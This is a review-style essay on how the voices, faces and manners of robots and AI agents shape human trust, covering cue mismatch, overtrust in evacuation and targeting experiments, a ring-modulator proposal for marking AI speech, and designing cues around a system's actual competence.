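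A robot's emotional signals can also conflict with the situation or with each other. In *Multimodal Integration of Emotional Signals from Voice, Body, and Context*, Tsiourti, Weiss and colleagues (2019) had 30 people each watch three film clips beside the robot Pepper. The clips were meant to make viewers happy, sad or surprised. After each one, Pepper turned to the viewer and described the scene in neutral words while expressing an emotion through its tone of voice and movements. The voice and movements either both suited the film, both clashed with it (as when the robot reacted happily to an injured boxer asking to see his son), or disagreed with each other.

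When Pepper's voice and body were both sad after the sad clip, nine out of ten people recognised the emotion. When one was sad and the other happy, only two out of nine said the robot was sad, and four said it was happy. When the cues mixed surprise and sadness, seven out of nine people called it surprise, about the same share as when both cues expressed surprise. The groups were tiny, but the results suggest that some combinations are much more confusing than others.

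People found Pepper less believable, less intelligent and less likeable both when its voice and body expressed different emotions and when its whole reaction did not suit the film. Neither fault was clearly worse, so matching a robot's voice to its body does little good if the emotion is wrong for the situation. Tsiourti and colleagues did not measure trust, but they cite an earlier study in which people trusted a robot less when its emotional response did not fit the user's state.

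This kind of mismatch is harder to dismiss as irrelevant to ability. The researchers told participants that the study tested whether the robot could detect emotions in films and react accordingly. A robot that reacts cheerfully to an injured boxer has failed at that task, so it is reasonable to think it less intelligent. A sad voice with happy gestures is weaker evidence of low ability, but it may still show that the robot is bad at expressing emotion, which matters if its job is to comfort people. The claim that a mismatch gives no information about reliability is strongest for mismatches in realism, such as a human voice in a mechanical body.

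### Whether to match on the human or the machine side

The trust scores in the talking-head experiment do not favour a humanlike match over a robotic one. Faraday Future could give Futurist a mouth and humanlike skin to match its fluent speech, or a robotic voice to match its mechanical head. A more humanlike face would be expensive and might fall into the uncanny valley, whereas the firm could probably change the voice with a software update.

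But people tend to dislike robotic voices. In *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, Schreibelmayr and Mara played one of five female voices to each of 163 people and told them it belonged to a service robot, which they were not shown. On a five-point scale for pleasantness, a real woman's voice scored 4.1 and a metallic voice 2.2. The more human the voice sounded to participants, the more willing they were to accept the robot in each of six settings, including navigation, banking and care.

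The bodies they imagined differed just as much. One listener who had heard a realistic voice pictured a young woman with light skin and blue eyes, while one who had heard a less realistic voice pictured a metal and plastic case with nothing human about it. A developer could therefore choose a voice that leads people to expect the body the robot has. But the experiment doesn't fit well with the argument from consistency. If any conflict between a voice and its speaker put people off, the real woman's voice should have done badly, because the researchers had said it was a robot's. Perhaps being told that a voice is a robot's isn't enough to create a conflict, and people need to see the body.

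In *Exploring the Appearance and Voice Mismatch of Virtual Characters* (Choi, Koilias and colleagues, 2023), 21 students in virtual reality solved jigsaw puzzles with a character that looked like either a man or a robot and had either a humanlike or a robotic voice. Each student tried all four combinations. They preferred the humanlike voice, rating it 3.75 out of 5 for likability against 2.99 for the robotic one, and felt safer with it (3.57 against 2.73). The researchers concluded that the humanlike voice improved people's impressions even when it came from the robot. They also cite Ferstl and colleagues, who recommend making a character's voice and movement as realistic as possible even if its appearance then fails to match.

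This is the strongest evidence against matching among these studies, partly because the humanlike voice came from a commercial synthesiser, as a real robot's voice often does. But the researchers made the robotic version by adding an echo and changing the pitch and speed, which may have made it unpleasant with any body. They also measured liking and perceived safety instead of trust, and the voice made no clear difference to how intelligent people thought the character was.

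Designers can make a voice sound like a machine without simply adding an echo to an ordinary one. *Sound design for HRI* argues that manufacturers often give robots voices that suit neither the robot nor its setting. It proposes balancing human and robotic qualities to fit the robot's body, partly so that users anthropomorphise the robot less.

A robot's features can also match one another without being human. Qoobo is a cushion-shaped robot with a swinging tail. Yip and Macdonald (2026), in *Anime, Animal or Animal Crossing?*, used augmented-reality headsets to give it different faces and sounds, and 24 volunteers ranked the combinations for clear emotion, empathy and appropriateness. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026), volunteers liked animal faces and noises, which suited the body. They ranked anime-style faces just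 as highly, and Yip suggests this was because the robot still seemed like a pet. They found emotions easier to read in human sounds than in animal sounds, but liked the human sounds less.

For a robot like Qoobo, matching seems to mean making the robot a believable creature, even an imaginary one. But a voice that people like can mislead them about what the robot can do. Some volunteers thought that "animalese", the nonsense speech of characters in the video game *Animal Crossing*, made the robot seem more intelligent than other sounds did.

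### Voices that belong to someone

Voice cloning can also create a mismatch of identity, in which a character speaks with the voice of someone the user knows. *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice* (Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the character then inherits that person's reputation. In the main study, 65 followers of two online content creators rated, from memory, the creator they knew better. They then rated an animated character that spoke once in a clone of that creator's voice and once in a clone of a stranger's.

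If the creator's reputation carried over to the character, the character's ratings should have been closer to the creator's when the character used the creator's voice. The study found no significant effect of this kind on trust. Of the eight qualities in the study, only extraversion showed one, and that could be chance, because eight independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time. An earlier pilot with 17 students and their lecturer's voice found effects on likability and agreeableness, but the larger study did not replicate them.

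Participants often remarked that the voice did not fit the character's appearance, slightly more often when the voice was familiar. Kuch and colleagues suggest that this mismatch helped prevent the creator's reputation from carrying over to the character. This is uncertain because people also complained about the character's stiff face and monotonous speech with both voices, and the researchers did not test a version whose face suited the voice. At most, a designer can conclude that using a trusted person's voice does not reliably make a character trusted.

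### More trust or better trust

Even if the 2007 trust result holds for modern robots, it shows only that matching raises trust. The talking heads gave no advice that could be right or wrong. The students risked their privacy by answering questions, but the same researchers read the answers whichever agent had asked, so the differences in trust were unrelated to how safe it was to answer.

This supports the claim that mismatches lower trust for irrelevant reasons, but it also means that matching raised it for irrelevant reasons. If 4.32 was about the right level of trust in an unfamiliar program that asks people what they feel guilty about, the matched agents produced overtrust. The fully human agent is the most worrying case, because students wrote over 50% more in answer to its questions than to the fully synthetic agent's, though it was no safer to confide in. A company that wanted its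 customers' secrets could treat the experiment as a reason to make its agents as human as possible.

Extra trust improves calibration only if the robot deserves it. Matching does not help users tell a reliable robot from an unreliable one, because the maker of an unreliable robot can match its voice and face just as easily.

A supporter of matching could reply that a mismatch distracts people from how well the machine performs. Without the mismatch, their trust would follow the machine's ability more closely, which Lee and See call better resolution. The experiments on voices and faces could not detect this benefit, because the talking heads had no accuracy to judge and the jigsaw partner put every piece in the right place.

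## The case for keeping audible and visible signs of the machine

People who want machines to keep sounding and looking like machines worry that a warm voice and an expressive face invite users to trust a system, tell it secrets and grow attached to it before it has done anything to earn this. The students' long answers to the fully human talking head illustrate the concern. Matching the voice and face more closely may increase the risk, because it removes oddities that might have reminded users they were talking to a machine.

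Companies have a motive to tune voices for engagement. The forum post *What should the norms around AI voices be?* points out that some voices are more persuasive than others, and that a company could test slight variations of a voice to see which keeps users most engaged. Such testing would probably favour persuasive voices even if nobody intended it, without making the answers any more accurate.

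A label is an obvious remedy, but people can miss or forget it. Someone may join a call late or overhear another person's robot, and someone who noticed the label may not be thinking about it ten minutes later. A sign in the voice is present in every word. Schneier and Raghavan want a mark that people can recognise in any language and from a single second of audio. They argue that an AI cannot be a friend, and is at best a tool and at worst a means of manipulation.

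*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists unnatural rhythm, robotic timbre and breaks between sounds among the faults that made early synthetic speech easy to detect. People now rely on weaker clues. In the scam-call experiment in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, listeners took stumbles and hesitations as signs of a real person, but the researchers had deliberately added such imperfections to the AI clips. Most listeners labelled six of the eight AI clips human. Barrington and colleagues found that the six recordings every listener classified correctly were all real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and "ums". They still advise people to ignore background noise because it varies so much between phone calls.

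A humanlike voice can also undo part of a label's effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, report a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed what it was. Adding interjections and filler words made them more responsive and reduced the negative effect of disclosure. A company could therefore comply with a disclosure rule while using a chattier voice to weaken the disclosure's effect. The chattier voice did not necessarily harm the drivers, because those who ignored the chatbot may have missed good jobs.

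### What a ring modulator does

Schneier and Raghavan want every talking machine to use a ring modulator, which multiplies one sound by another. They suggest a frequency between 30 and 80 Hz (cycles per second) and an amplitude of at least 20%. The effect is familiar from the Daleks, the robotic villains of the 1960s television series *Doctor Who*, whose voices came from an actor speaking through a ring modulator set to about 30 Hz. It takes little computing power and works in real time. To demonstrate it, they applied it to an AI-generated podcast about their essay, using a 50-line program that an AI model had written.

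If the input is a pure tone of frequency *f* and the modulator is a tone of frequency *m*, multiplying them gives

cos(2π*ft*) × cos(2π*mt*) = ½ cos(2π(*f* − *m*)*t*) + ½ cos(2π(*f* + *m*)*t*)

The original tone disappears, leaving one tone *m* below it and another *m* above it, each half as strong as the original.

The proposal does not define "amplitude", but the natural reading is that it is the share of the modulated sound in a mix with the original. If *x*(*t*) is the voice and *a* is that share, the output is

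*y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) × [(1 − *a*) + *a* cos(2π*mt*)]

If the input is a 200 Hz tone, roughly the pitch of many women's voices, and *m* is 30 Hz and *a* is 0.2, the output contains the original tone at 0.8 of its former strength and two new tones, at 170 Hz and 230 Hz, with a strength of 0.1 each. The new tones are about 18 decibels quieter than the remaining original tone. The bracketed part of the formula swings between 0.6 and 1 thirty times a second, so the voice's loudness also flutters rapidly.

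A real voice consists of tones at multiples of its pitch, here 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on. The modulator adds a pair of tones around each one, such as 370 and 430 Hz around 400 Hz. These new tones are not multiples of the pitch, so the voice sounds less human. Listeners should still understand most of the words, because they tell vowels apart by which broad frequency bands are strong, and a 30 Hz shift hardly changes that.

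### Listeners who struggle, bad lines and fraudsters

Schneier and Raghavan say that a ring modulator does not affect how intelligible a voice is. *Roughness perception* offers some support, noting that researchers generally consider fluctuations of 30 to 150 Hz irrelevant to human communication. But one commenter on the essay, who has mild hearing loss, found the stronger clip, at 40%, almost too garbled to understand, and another said that listening to the clips through headphones hurt. The stronger clip may have been harder to understand because, at 40%, the multiplier in the formula falls to 0.2 in every cycle, so the voice repeatedly drops to a fifth of its peak strength.

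A few comments don't measure intelligibility, but they identify a real problem. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) cites research by Ma and Tang on the intelligibility benefits of modern synthetic speech, including for people with hearing loss listening in difficult conditions. Distorting the speech could undo those benefits. A sensible rule would set the weakest effect that most people recognise, test it with hard-of-hearing listeners and let users who need a clear voice turn it off. The option to turn it off works best on a person's own device, because when a phone agent calls a stranger, the listener's needs are unknown.

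Several other readers said that the clips sounded like a poor connection or over-compressed audio, not a robot. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because people who mistake the mark for a fault won't learn from it that they are talking to a machine. Schneier and Raghavan expect people to catch on quickly once the effect is common. That is plausible, but listeners most need the mark on phone calls, where they can't see a body and a bad line is the most likely explanation for the sound. Listeners in the same room as a robot would not mistake the effect for a bad phone line.

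Fraudsters can leave the modulator out. Schneier and Raghavan accept this but argue that most AI speech will come from major companies' voice services, so the rule would still cover the bulk of it. One reader replied that the rule would protect people only from honest companies while making them more vulnerable to criminals. Both sides are partly right, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that, of 1,000 callers who sound natural, 600 are people, 380 are companies' AI agents and 20 are scammers using cloned voices. If all the companies' agents adopt the modulator, 620 natural-sounding callers remain, and 97% of them are people, up from 60%. A natural voice is then much better evidence that the caller is a person. But the same 20 scammers now make up 3.2% of natural-sounding callers, up from 2%, and people have more reason to believe them.

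Schneier and Raghavan also expect people to learn that a relative's voice urgently asking for money may be a clone. The rule would make this harder to remember because it would teach people that natural voices are usually human. It is better suited to reminding people that a robot they use every day is a machine than to stopping fraud. Families can better protect themselves from fraud by hanging up and calling the relative back.

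### Humanlike voices and security risk

A University of Kansas study offers some evidence that pleasant voices distract people from risk. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (KU News, October 2026) reports that Andrew Chen's team surveyed 277 users of AI voice assistants. Users who found an assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlike qualities affected perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, with no direct effect. Chen also found that perceived risk fell at an increasing rate as people became more comfortable.

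Chen's explanation is that people cannot easily inspect the technology behind the voice, so they judge it by how it makes them feel. This would be a clear failure of calibration, since a friendly voice is no evidence of how well a company protects its recordings. AIhub's *Navigating the new era of commerce* (2024) describes an earlier study that found a similar chain of effects when participants listened to clips of Alexa, Google Home and Siri. A humanlike voice gave them a stronger sense that someone was present, which made the assistant seem friendlier and left them feeling safer.

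The Kansas study relied on a survey analysed with structural equation modelling, which estimates how well a proposed chain of causes fits the answers. It cannot show that a humanlike voice made users worry less, because people who already like their assistant may both describe it as more humanlike and worry less about it. It also cannot show whether users' worries were justified. Better evidence would come from an experiment that gave the same assistant different voices and then asked people for information they ought to withhold.

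### Following a faulty robot through smoke

Striking evidence of overtrust comes from an experiment by Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot guided each participant to a room, and the researchers then staged a fire to test whether the participant would follow it. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the robot as brightly coloured, with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. A hidden researcher controlled it. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, it performed badly, for example by entering the wrong room and driving in circles.

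While participants sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, lit with red LEDs, using white "arms" to point them to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed it, although they could have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs. In smaller follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

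This shows how far overtrust can go, but it fits poorly with the case for machine cues. The robot looked like a machine and was labelled as one, and mistaking it for a person does not seem to be why people trusted it. The researchers suspect that it became an authority figure under time pressure. One of them, Wagner, said people seem to believe that robots know more about the world than they really do and never make mistakes. If so, reminding people that they were following a robot might even have made them more obedient.

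The researchers, however, concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either always work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning", as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016). A warning light that comes on when navigation fails would meet this requirement, but a permanently robotic voice would not, because it sounds the same whether the robot is right or wrong.

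Other evacuation studies found that people do not always follow the robot. *The Development of Overtrust* notes that people did not follow a faulty robot in the team's earlier virtual experiments, where they faced no direct harm, and suggests that people in danger may be more willing to shift responsibility to the machine. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) simulated an evacuation in which the robot and the crowd went different ways, and found that people were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. But *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) says that people in the group's earlier simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. The 26 out of 26 result is therefore best read as applying to one person alone with one robot in a smoky hallway.

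### Do humanlike robots attract more overtrust?

A supporter of machine cues can concede that people overtrust mechanical robots and argue that they overtrust humanlike ones more. This was still an open question in 2022, when Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, called the effect of a robot's anthropomorphism on evacuees speculative. They planned to compare a humanoid with a wheeled robot with arms. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, described a version of the simulation in which the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a simulated shooting begins, then tries to lead the participant past nearby exits and towards the gunman. In a third condition, the robot switches itself off to show what people do without its advice.

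In virtual emergencies run by Holbrook's laboratory, people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of the laboratory. The profile does not give the size of the difference. Holbrook recommends that designers avoid making robots too humanlike in some contexts, because faces, voices and gestures that strengthen social connection may also increase risk.

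A separate experiment, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), found a small difference. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which it had been. A robot, which had told them it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

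In the second of two experiments, 423 people online each worked with one of three virtual robots. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their choice in 67.9% of cases if it was a humanoid with facial expressions and gestures, 68.9% if it was a motionless machine that gave the same kinds of spoken replies, and 65.1% if it was the same machine but gave its verdicts only in a text box and did not react to their choices. Removing the human body made no clear difference, and removing the conversation as well reduced reversals by about three percentage points. The advice was random, so people should have ignored it, but their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% when the robot disagreed.

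Conversation seems to have mattered slightly more than appearance, which favours putting a machine cue in the voice. But the experiment did not compare a human voice with a robotic one, and even the text-only machine persuaded people about two-thirds of the time. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a humanlike body might matter more in social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions, than in classifying images.

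The Debrief reports a study in which people trusted a non-humanoid robot less than a humanoid one with every caregiving job, including looking after personal information, where a robot's body makes no difference. They also saw it as less intelligent, likable and alive. This supports the claim that a human shape leads people to trust a robot more than is justified, but it is equally good evidence that people trust mechanical-looking robots less than they may deserve.

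### Is a humanlike machine deceptive?

Part of the case is ethical and does not depend on how much people follow a robot's advice. The objection is that a robot that sighs, hesitates or seems pleased to see someone gives a false impression of having an inner life. Its makers know that people respond to such cues, and may profit when a lonely customer becomes attached to it. They can be at fault even if the robot never claims to be human, because people can mislead by their manner as well as their words.

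In 2010 a group convened by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public research funder, included a version of this objection in its principles of robotics. The fourth principle, as reproduced in Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI*, is that robots are manufactured artefacts, that designers should not make them deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that "their machine nature should be transparent". The principle has no legal force. Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that nobody had required the group to produce a document, but the academics present wanted something to show for their time.

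The principle rules out deception that exploits vulnerable users but is less clear about a robot that gives an ordinary adult a false impression for harmless reasons. "Transparent" could mean exposed joints, a robotic voice or just a plain statement. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) call the principle a step in the right direction but want a more detailed account, because researchers disagree about what counts as deception in robotics and when designers should avoid it. Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, questions whether the principle is correct about the nature of robots.

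A person can know that a companion robot is a machine and still believe that it would miss them. Defenders of humanlike robots can argue that most users know a robot is a machine, so they are no more deceived than children who talk to dolls or adults who cry at films. This is a good answer to the charge that humanlike robots make people believe they are talking to a human, but a weaker answer to the charge that they make people feel understood or cared for by something that may not understand or care.

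Machine cues are better at showing people that they are dealing with a machine than at correcting what they believe about a machine they already recognize. A caller who hears a metallic voice may learn that the speaker is not human. The owner of a companion robot has known that for months, so a metallic voice could help only by making the robot feel less like a friend, and some owners would reasonably object to that. The ethical argument for machine cues is therefore strongest for unfamiliar voices on the phone, and for children or people with dementia who may be unsure what they are talking to.

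### Recognisable or unsettling

Schneier and Raghavan argue that people should be able to recognise a machine as a machine. Readers can easily confuse this with the claim that a machine should be unsettling, because some discomfort usefully keeps people on their guard. Schneier and Raghavan chose the ring modulator because audiences already associate it with robots, and an effect that everyone found pleasant would suit their purpose just as well.

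Their frequencies may unsettle people anyway. A sound seems rough when its loudness fluctuates quickly. In *The rough sound of salience enhances aversion through neural synchronisation*, Arnal, Kleinschmidt and colleagues (2019) place this effect between 30 and 150 Hz, a range that alarm signals use to get attention. *Rough is salient* reports that people who listened to trains of clicks at rates from 10 to 250 Hz found those at 40 Hz the most unpleasant relative to their intensity. *Auditory roughness elicits defense reactions* adds that screams and distressed babies' cries contain the same kind of fluctuation. The proposed band of 30 to 80 Hz lies entirely within the rough range.

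A voice with a 20% effect is much less harsh than clicks, so a modulated assistant may not sound like an alarm. But if people in an experiment were more careful with a ring-modulated voice, it could be because the effect reminded them that they were talking to a machine, or just because they disliked the noise. Comparing it with a smooth but obviously synthetic voice would help separate the two causes.

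Designers can make a voice recognisable as a machine's without making it rough. One reader of the essay suggested reducing the voice's expressiveness until it sounded like a very dull human. Flatter intonation, plain wording and no filler words would make it more pleasant to hear than a rough voice, although people might mistake it for a bored call-centre worker.

A machine also doesn't need mismatched cues to be recognisable as one. Gong and Nass's fully synthetic agent was obviously artificial, and people trusted it no less for that. A ring modulator would remove Futurist's mismatch, but it would create one on an android with lifelike skin.

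## The case for tying cues to what the machine can do

Some researchers want designers to choose a robot's cues according to what it can do. A homework robot can be bad at history whether its voice and face match perfectly or it talks like a Dalek, and a child cannot tell from either persona which answers to doubt. For these researchers, the mismatch that matters is between the ability a persona suggests and the ability the system has. In their view, a human voice in a mechanical head does no harm if the robot understands people as well as its speech suggests, but an android that looks wise and gives poor advice is badly designed even if all its parts match.

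Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. They call the goal perceptual alignment, meaning that users correctly infer a robot's abilities, reliability, safety limits and role. People start guessing these from the robot's appearance and manner before it has done anything. A soft robot looks gentle, for example, but a soft body does not guarantee that the robot limits the force it uses. In a caregiving study the paper cites, one brief encounter with a soft gripper raised people's trust in robots.

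Someone who expects too much of a robot may come into unexpected physical contact with it. Expecting too little is usually less dangerous, but the mistake tends to last because people who expect little of a robot don't try the things it does well. Accurate expectations would reduce both overtrust, which the case for machine cues is mainly about, and undertrust, which the case for matching is mainly about.

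Tying cues to capability also ranks designs differently. The students in Gong and Nass's study trusted the fully human talking head and the fully synthetic one equally, so an advocate of matching could accept either. But both heads asked the same questions and understood equally little, so the fully human one was more misleading if a human face suggests more understanding than a cartoonish one. A designer can avoid that suggestion by leaving out the face. *Humanoid Factors* holds that a humanoid does not need a realistic face, as long as people can read its posture, gaze and approach.

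### The adaptation gap

Komatsu and Yamada (2011), in *Adaptation gap hypothesis*, proposed a simple measure of how far a machine exceeds or falls short of what people expect:

adaptation gap = perceived function − expected function

Expected function is what a user thinks the machine can do before using it, and perceived function is what they think afterwards. Komatsu and Yamada predicted that a negative gap, where perceived function falls below expected function, would disappoint people and make them stop using the machine, while a positive gap would keep them interested. With no gap, people would regard the machine as just an instrument.

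They tested this on 20 Japanese university students playing a video game in which one of three hills hid a gold coin. A robot beside each student suggested a hill by barking or beeping once, twice or three times. Half the students had AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and the others had a robot built from LEGO's MindStorms kit. An experimenter in the next room controlled both robots and made each right 60% of the time. The students judged the robot's function before and after the game and also completed a questionnaire, scored out of 63, about their impression of it.

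| Group | Expected function | Perceived function | Change in impression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive gap (9 students) | 42.6% | 63.4% | +4.9 |
| Negative gap (10 students) | 68.7% | 51.0% | −3.4 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that high expectations cause disappointment. A student who happened to notice the robot's successes would rate its function higher and like it more, whatever they had expected. A better test would randomly give people high or low expectations.

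The type of robot made no clear difference to what the students expected or how much they liked the robot. This counts against the view that a robot's body largely determines what people expect of it, although a comparison of two groups of ten students could easily miss a modest effect. Komatsu and Yamada concluded that the students' ideas about the robots varied too much for appearance alone to produce a uniform expectation.

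Students with a positive gap also did not score significantly higher in the game than those with a negative one. A coin was worth one point in the first 80 rounds and ten in the last 20, so a student who always followed the robot would have scored about 168 on average. That was the best strategy, because each of the other two hills had only a 20% chance of hiding the coin. Overall, the students averaged about 142, which suggests that they rejected roughly a quarter of the robot's suggestions.

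A positive gap is also a different goal from calibrated trust. If the hypothesis is right, a designer who wants people to like a robot should make it look less capable than it is, and Komatsu and Yamada hoped to find ways of lowering expectations for this purpose. For calibrated trust, the designer should aim for no gap, even if the robot then seems like a mere instrument.

Komatsu and Yamada suggested that the gap might explain the uncanny valley, because people expect humanlike function from a humanlike body and the robot then falls short. Some of the unease that other researchers attribute to clashing cues could therefore be disappointment. Their experiment did not test this.

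### Fitting a robot to its job

The appearance people want in a robot depends on its job. Goetz, Kiesler and Powers (2003), in *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation*, compared two ideas about what makes people cooperate with a robot. One was that an attractive, cheerful robot does best whatever the task. The other was that a robot's looks and manner should suit the task, with a more humanlike robot for sociable jobs and a serious manner for serious work.

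In their first experiment, which used drawings of 12 robot heads, Goetz and colleagues found that people preferred robots whose human likeness matched how sociable the job was. In two further experiments, people complied more with a robot whose manner matched the seriousness of the task. In a separate experiment, the team found that people complied more with a serious, caring robot than with a playful one when the task took effort.

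These results are a good reason not to make every robot as charming as possible. But a serious manner isn't evidence of skill. Compliance is good only if the robot's instructions are good, and a suitably serious manner might also make people more likely to follow harmful ones. Designing a robot to suit its role can show people what it is for, but they still need to know how well it does the job.

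Krop, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Expertise, Humanness, and Congruence on Perceived Trust, Warmth, Competence*, compared the effects of a mentor's fit with the setting and its claimed expertise. Participants imagined starting their first day as a research manager at a toy factory. They had seven and a half minutes to read a manual and notes on their colleagues, too little time to take everything in. They then watched three videos in which an animated mentor advised them on a production line, a broken robot arm and a staffing decision. The researchers introduced the mentor as an expert or a novice, and as a human colleague or an AI. The mentor looked like a factory worker, an office worker or a physician.

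People trusted the expert more and were more willing to follow its advice. The difference in trust accounted for about 23% of the variation that remained after allowing for the other factors. Whether the mentor looked right for a factory made no clear difference to trust or to willingness to follow advice. When Krop and colleagues controlled for perceived competence, people were slightly more inclined to use a mentor that suited the factory, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

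The test of fit was weak, however. Only 43% of the people who saw the physician recognised the character as one, and most of the others took it for a factory worker or a food chemist. Krop and colleagues dropped that condition, which reduced the sample from 103 people to 68. That left a factory worker and an office worker, and people did not find the office worker significantly less plausible in the factory. The measure of willingness to follow advice was also unreliable. Its internal consistency, or how closely answers to related questions agree, was 0.37, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

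The supposed expert was also no better than the novice. Every conversation ended with the mentor recommending a course of action with a high risk of failure, but people were more willing to take this advice from the supposed expert. They seemed to care more about the mentor's competence than its clothes, but a mere claim of competence was enough for them.

People may depend less on such claims when they can see how good the advice is. That would fit the 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp, in which people reported more trust in more humanlike agents, but their use of the advice depended mainly on how good it was. If so, a misleading persona should do the most damage where users get little feedback or get it too late, as they might with advice about medicines.

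### An expressive robot that starts making mistakes

A robot's manner can also affect how people react when it fails. *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the experiment where Pepper's errors lowered both reported trust and the robot's influence on decisions. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met a motionless Pepper that delivered the same lines without these signals. A hidden operator controlled both versions from a script.

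Each man had three rounds with Pepper, each starting with a four-minute chat about a subject such as travel or superpowers. He then chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one he had not chosen. Next he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's critique and could then change his ranking. Pepper made no errors in the first two rounds. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons for its choices, interrupted the man and asked him to repeat himself.

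The researchers surveyed the men about trust after each round and used video to count how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They took saliva samples at three points to measure oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding. A forehead sensor tracked oxygen levels in the front of the brain as an indicator of activity there.

Pepper's errors reduced its influence by more than half, and reported trust fell sharply for both versions. The men had engaged more with the expressive Pepper, but this did not prevent these losses.

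When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity rose in a brain region that monitors uncertainty and broken expectations, and in another that helps people work out what someone else intends. The two regions also became more closely coordinated. None of this happened with the motionless robot. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people treat a mistake as a social offence when the robot is expressive and as a technical fault when it is motionless.

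Oxytocin rose when the robot made errors, which surprised the researchers because they associated the hormone with closeness. When the expressive robot made errors, men with higher oxytocin trusted it less and took its advice less often. Topoglu and colleagues think the hormone may make people more alert to broken social rules.

With the expressive robot, closer coordination between the two brain regions predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which in turn predicted less influence. The researchers did not find this chain with the motionless robot, but they describe the analysis as exploratory, and the groups were small. In a simple analysis of 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so a link that exists in both groups could easily be significant in only one. The errors also came in the last round, when the men may have been tired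 or bored. Topoglu and colleagues report that checks using a different order gave slight support for the same pattern.

Accounts of the experiment differ on how much expressiveness mattered. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. But Drexel University describes a sharp fall with both, and Ayaz and colleagues say that errors damaged trust and influence "whether or not the robot was expressive". The best-supported difference is that falling trust affected the men's decisions only with the expressive robot. All the participants were young men and Pepper was the only robot, so even this difference may not hold for other people or robots. *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants' Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (2025), a study of similar errors by other researchers,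 also combined self-reports with behavioural and physiological measures.

### Better calibration or greater fragility

The stronger link between trust and behaviour could be an improvement. Someone who stops trusting a robot should usually stop taking its advice, but people do not always. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment with a home robot that was obviously malfunctioning. People rated it as less reliable but still did what it asked, even when the action was irreversible or put their privacy at risk. Pepper's reasoning in the third round was bad, so its loss of influence was appropriate. If an expressive manner makes people act on their doubts, it could prevent some overtrust.

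Krueger and de Visser see the link more as a weakness. Krueger says that expressiveness brings both engagement and fragility, and de Visser says that it raises expectations the robot then fails to meet. The men may partly have been punishing Pepper for the rudeness of interrupting. But an interruption is poor evidence about whether a robot knows which item would be most useful on a desert island, and a man who was annoyed with Pepper might have rejected good advice as well.

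These readings predict different values of *h* and *f*, the shares of right and wrong advice that people follow. Suppose a man at first follows 60% of a robot's advice, whether right or wrong. If the robot's errors improve his calibration, he might afterwards follow 55% of its right advice and 15% of its wrong advice. If they only lower his trust in the robot, he might follow 25% of each. If the robot then gives him only wrong advice, the share he follows falls by more than half in both cases.

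The experiment with Pepper cannot separate the effects of bad manners from those of bad reasoning, because both came in the same round. There is also no right answer to which of five paintings someone prefers. Many of the errors were social, so annoyance probably explains at least part of the effect.

Still, the men's reaction was partly fair. A robot that nods and murmurs "uh-huh" seems to be following the conversation, so when it interrupts and misses the point, it fails at something it appeared able to do. A robot with good judgement but poor conversational skills might do better with a plainer manner. De Visser's main advice, to make the robot reliable first, follows from the simpler finding that errors damaged both versions.

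### Cues that change with competence

A fixed persona cannot match an ability that varies by subject. The homework robot gets 95% of arithmetic questions and 55% of history questions right, so no single voice or face suits both subjects. It could instead sound confident about arithmetic and hesitant about history.

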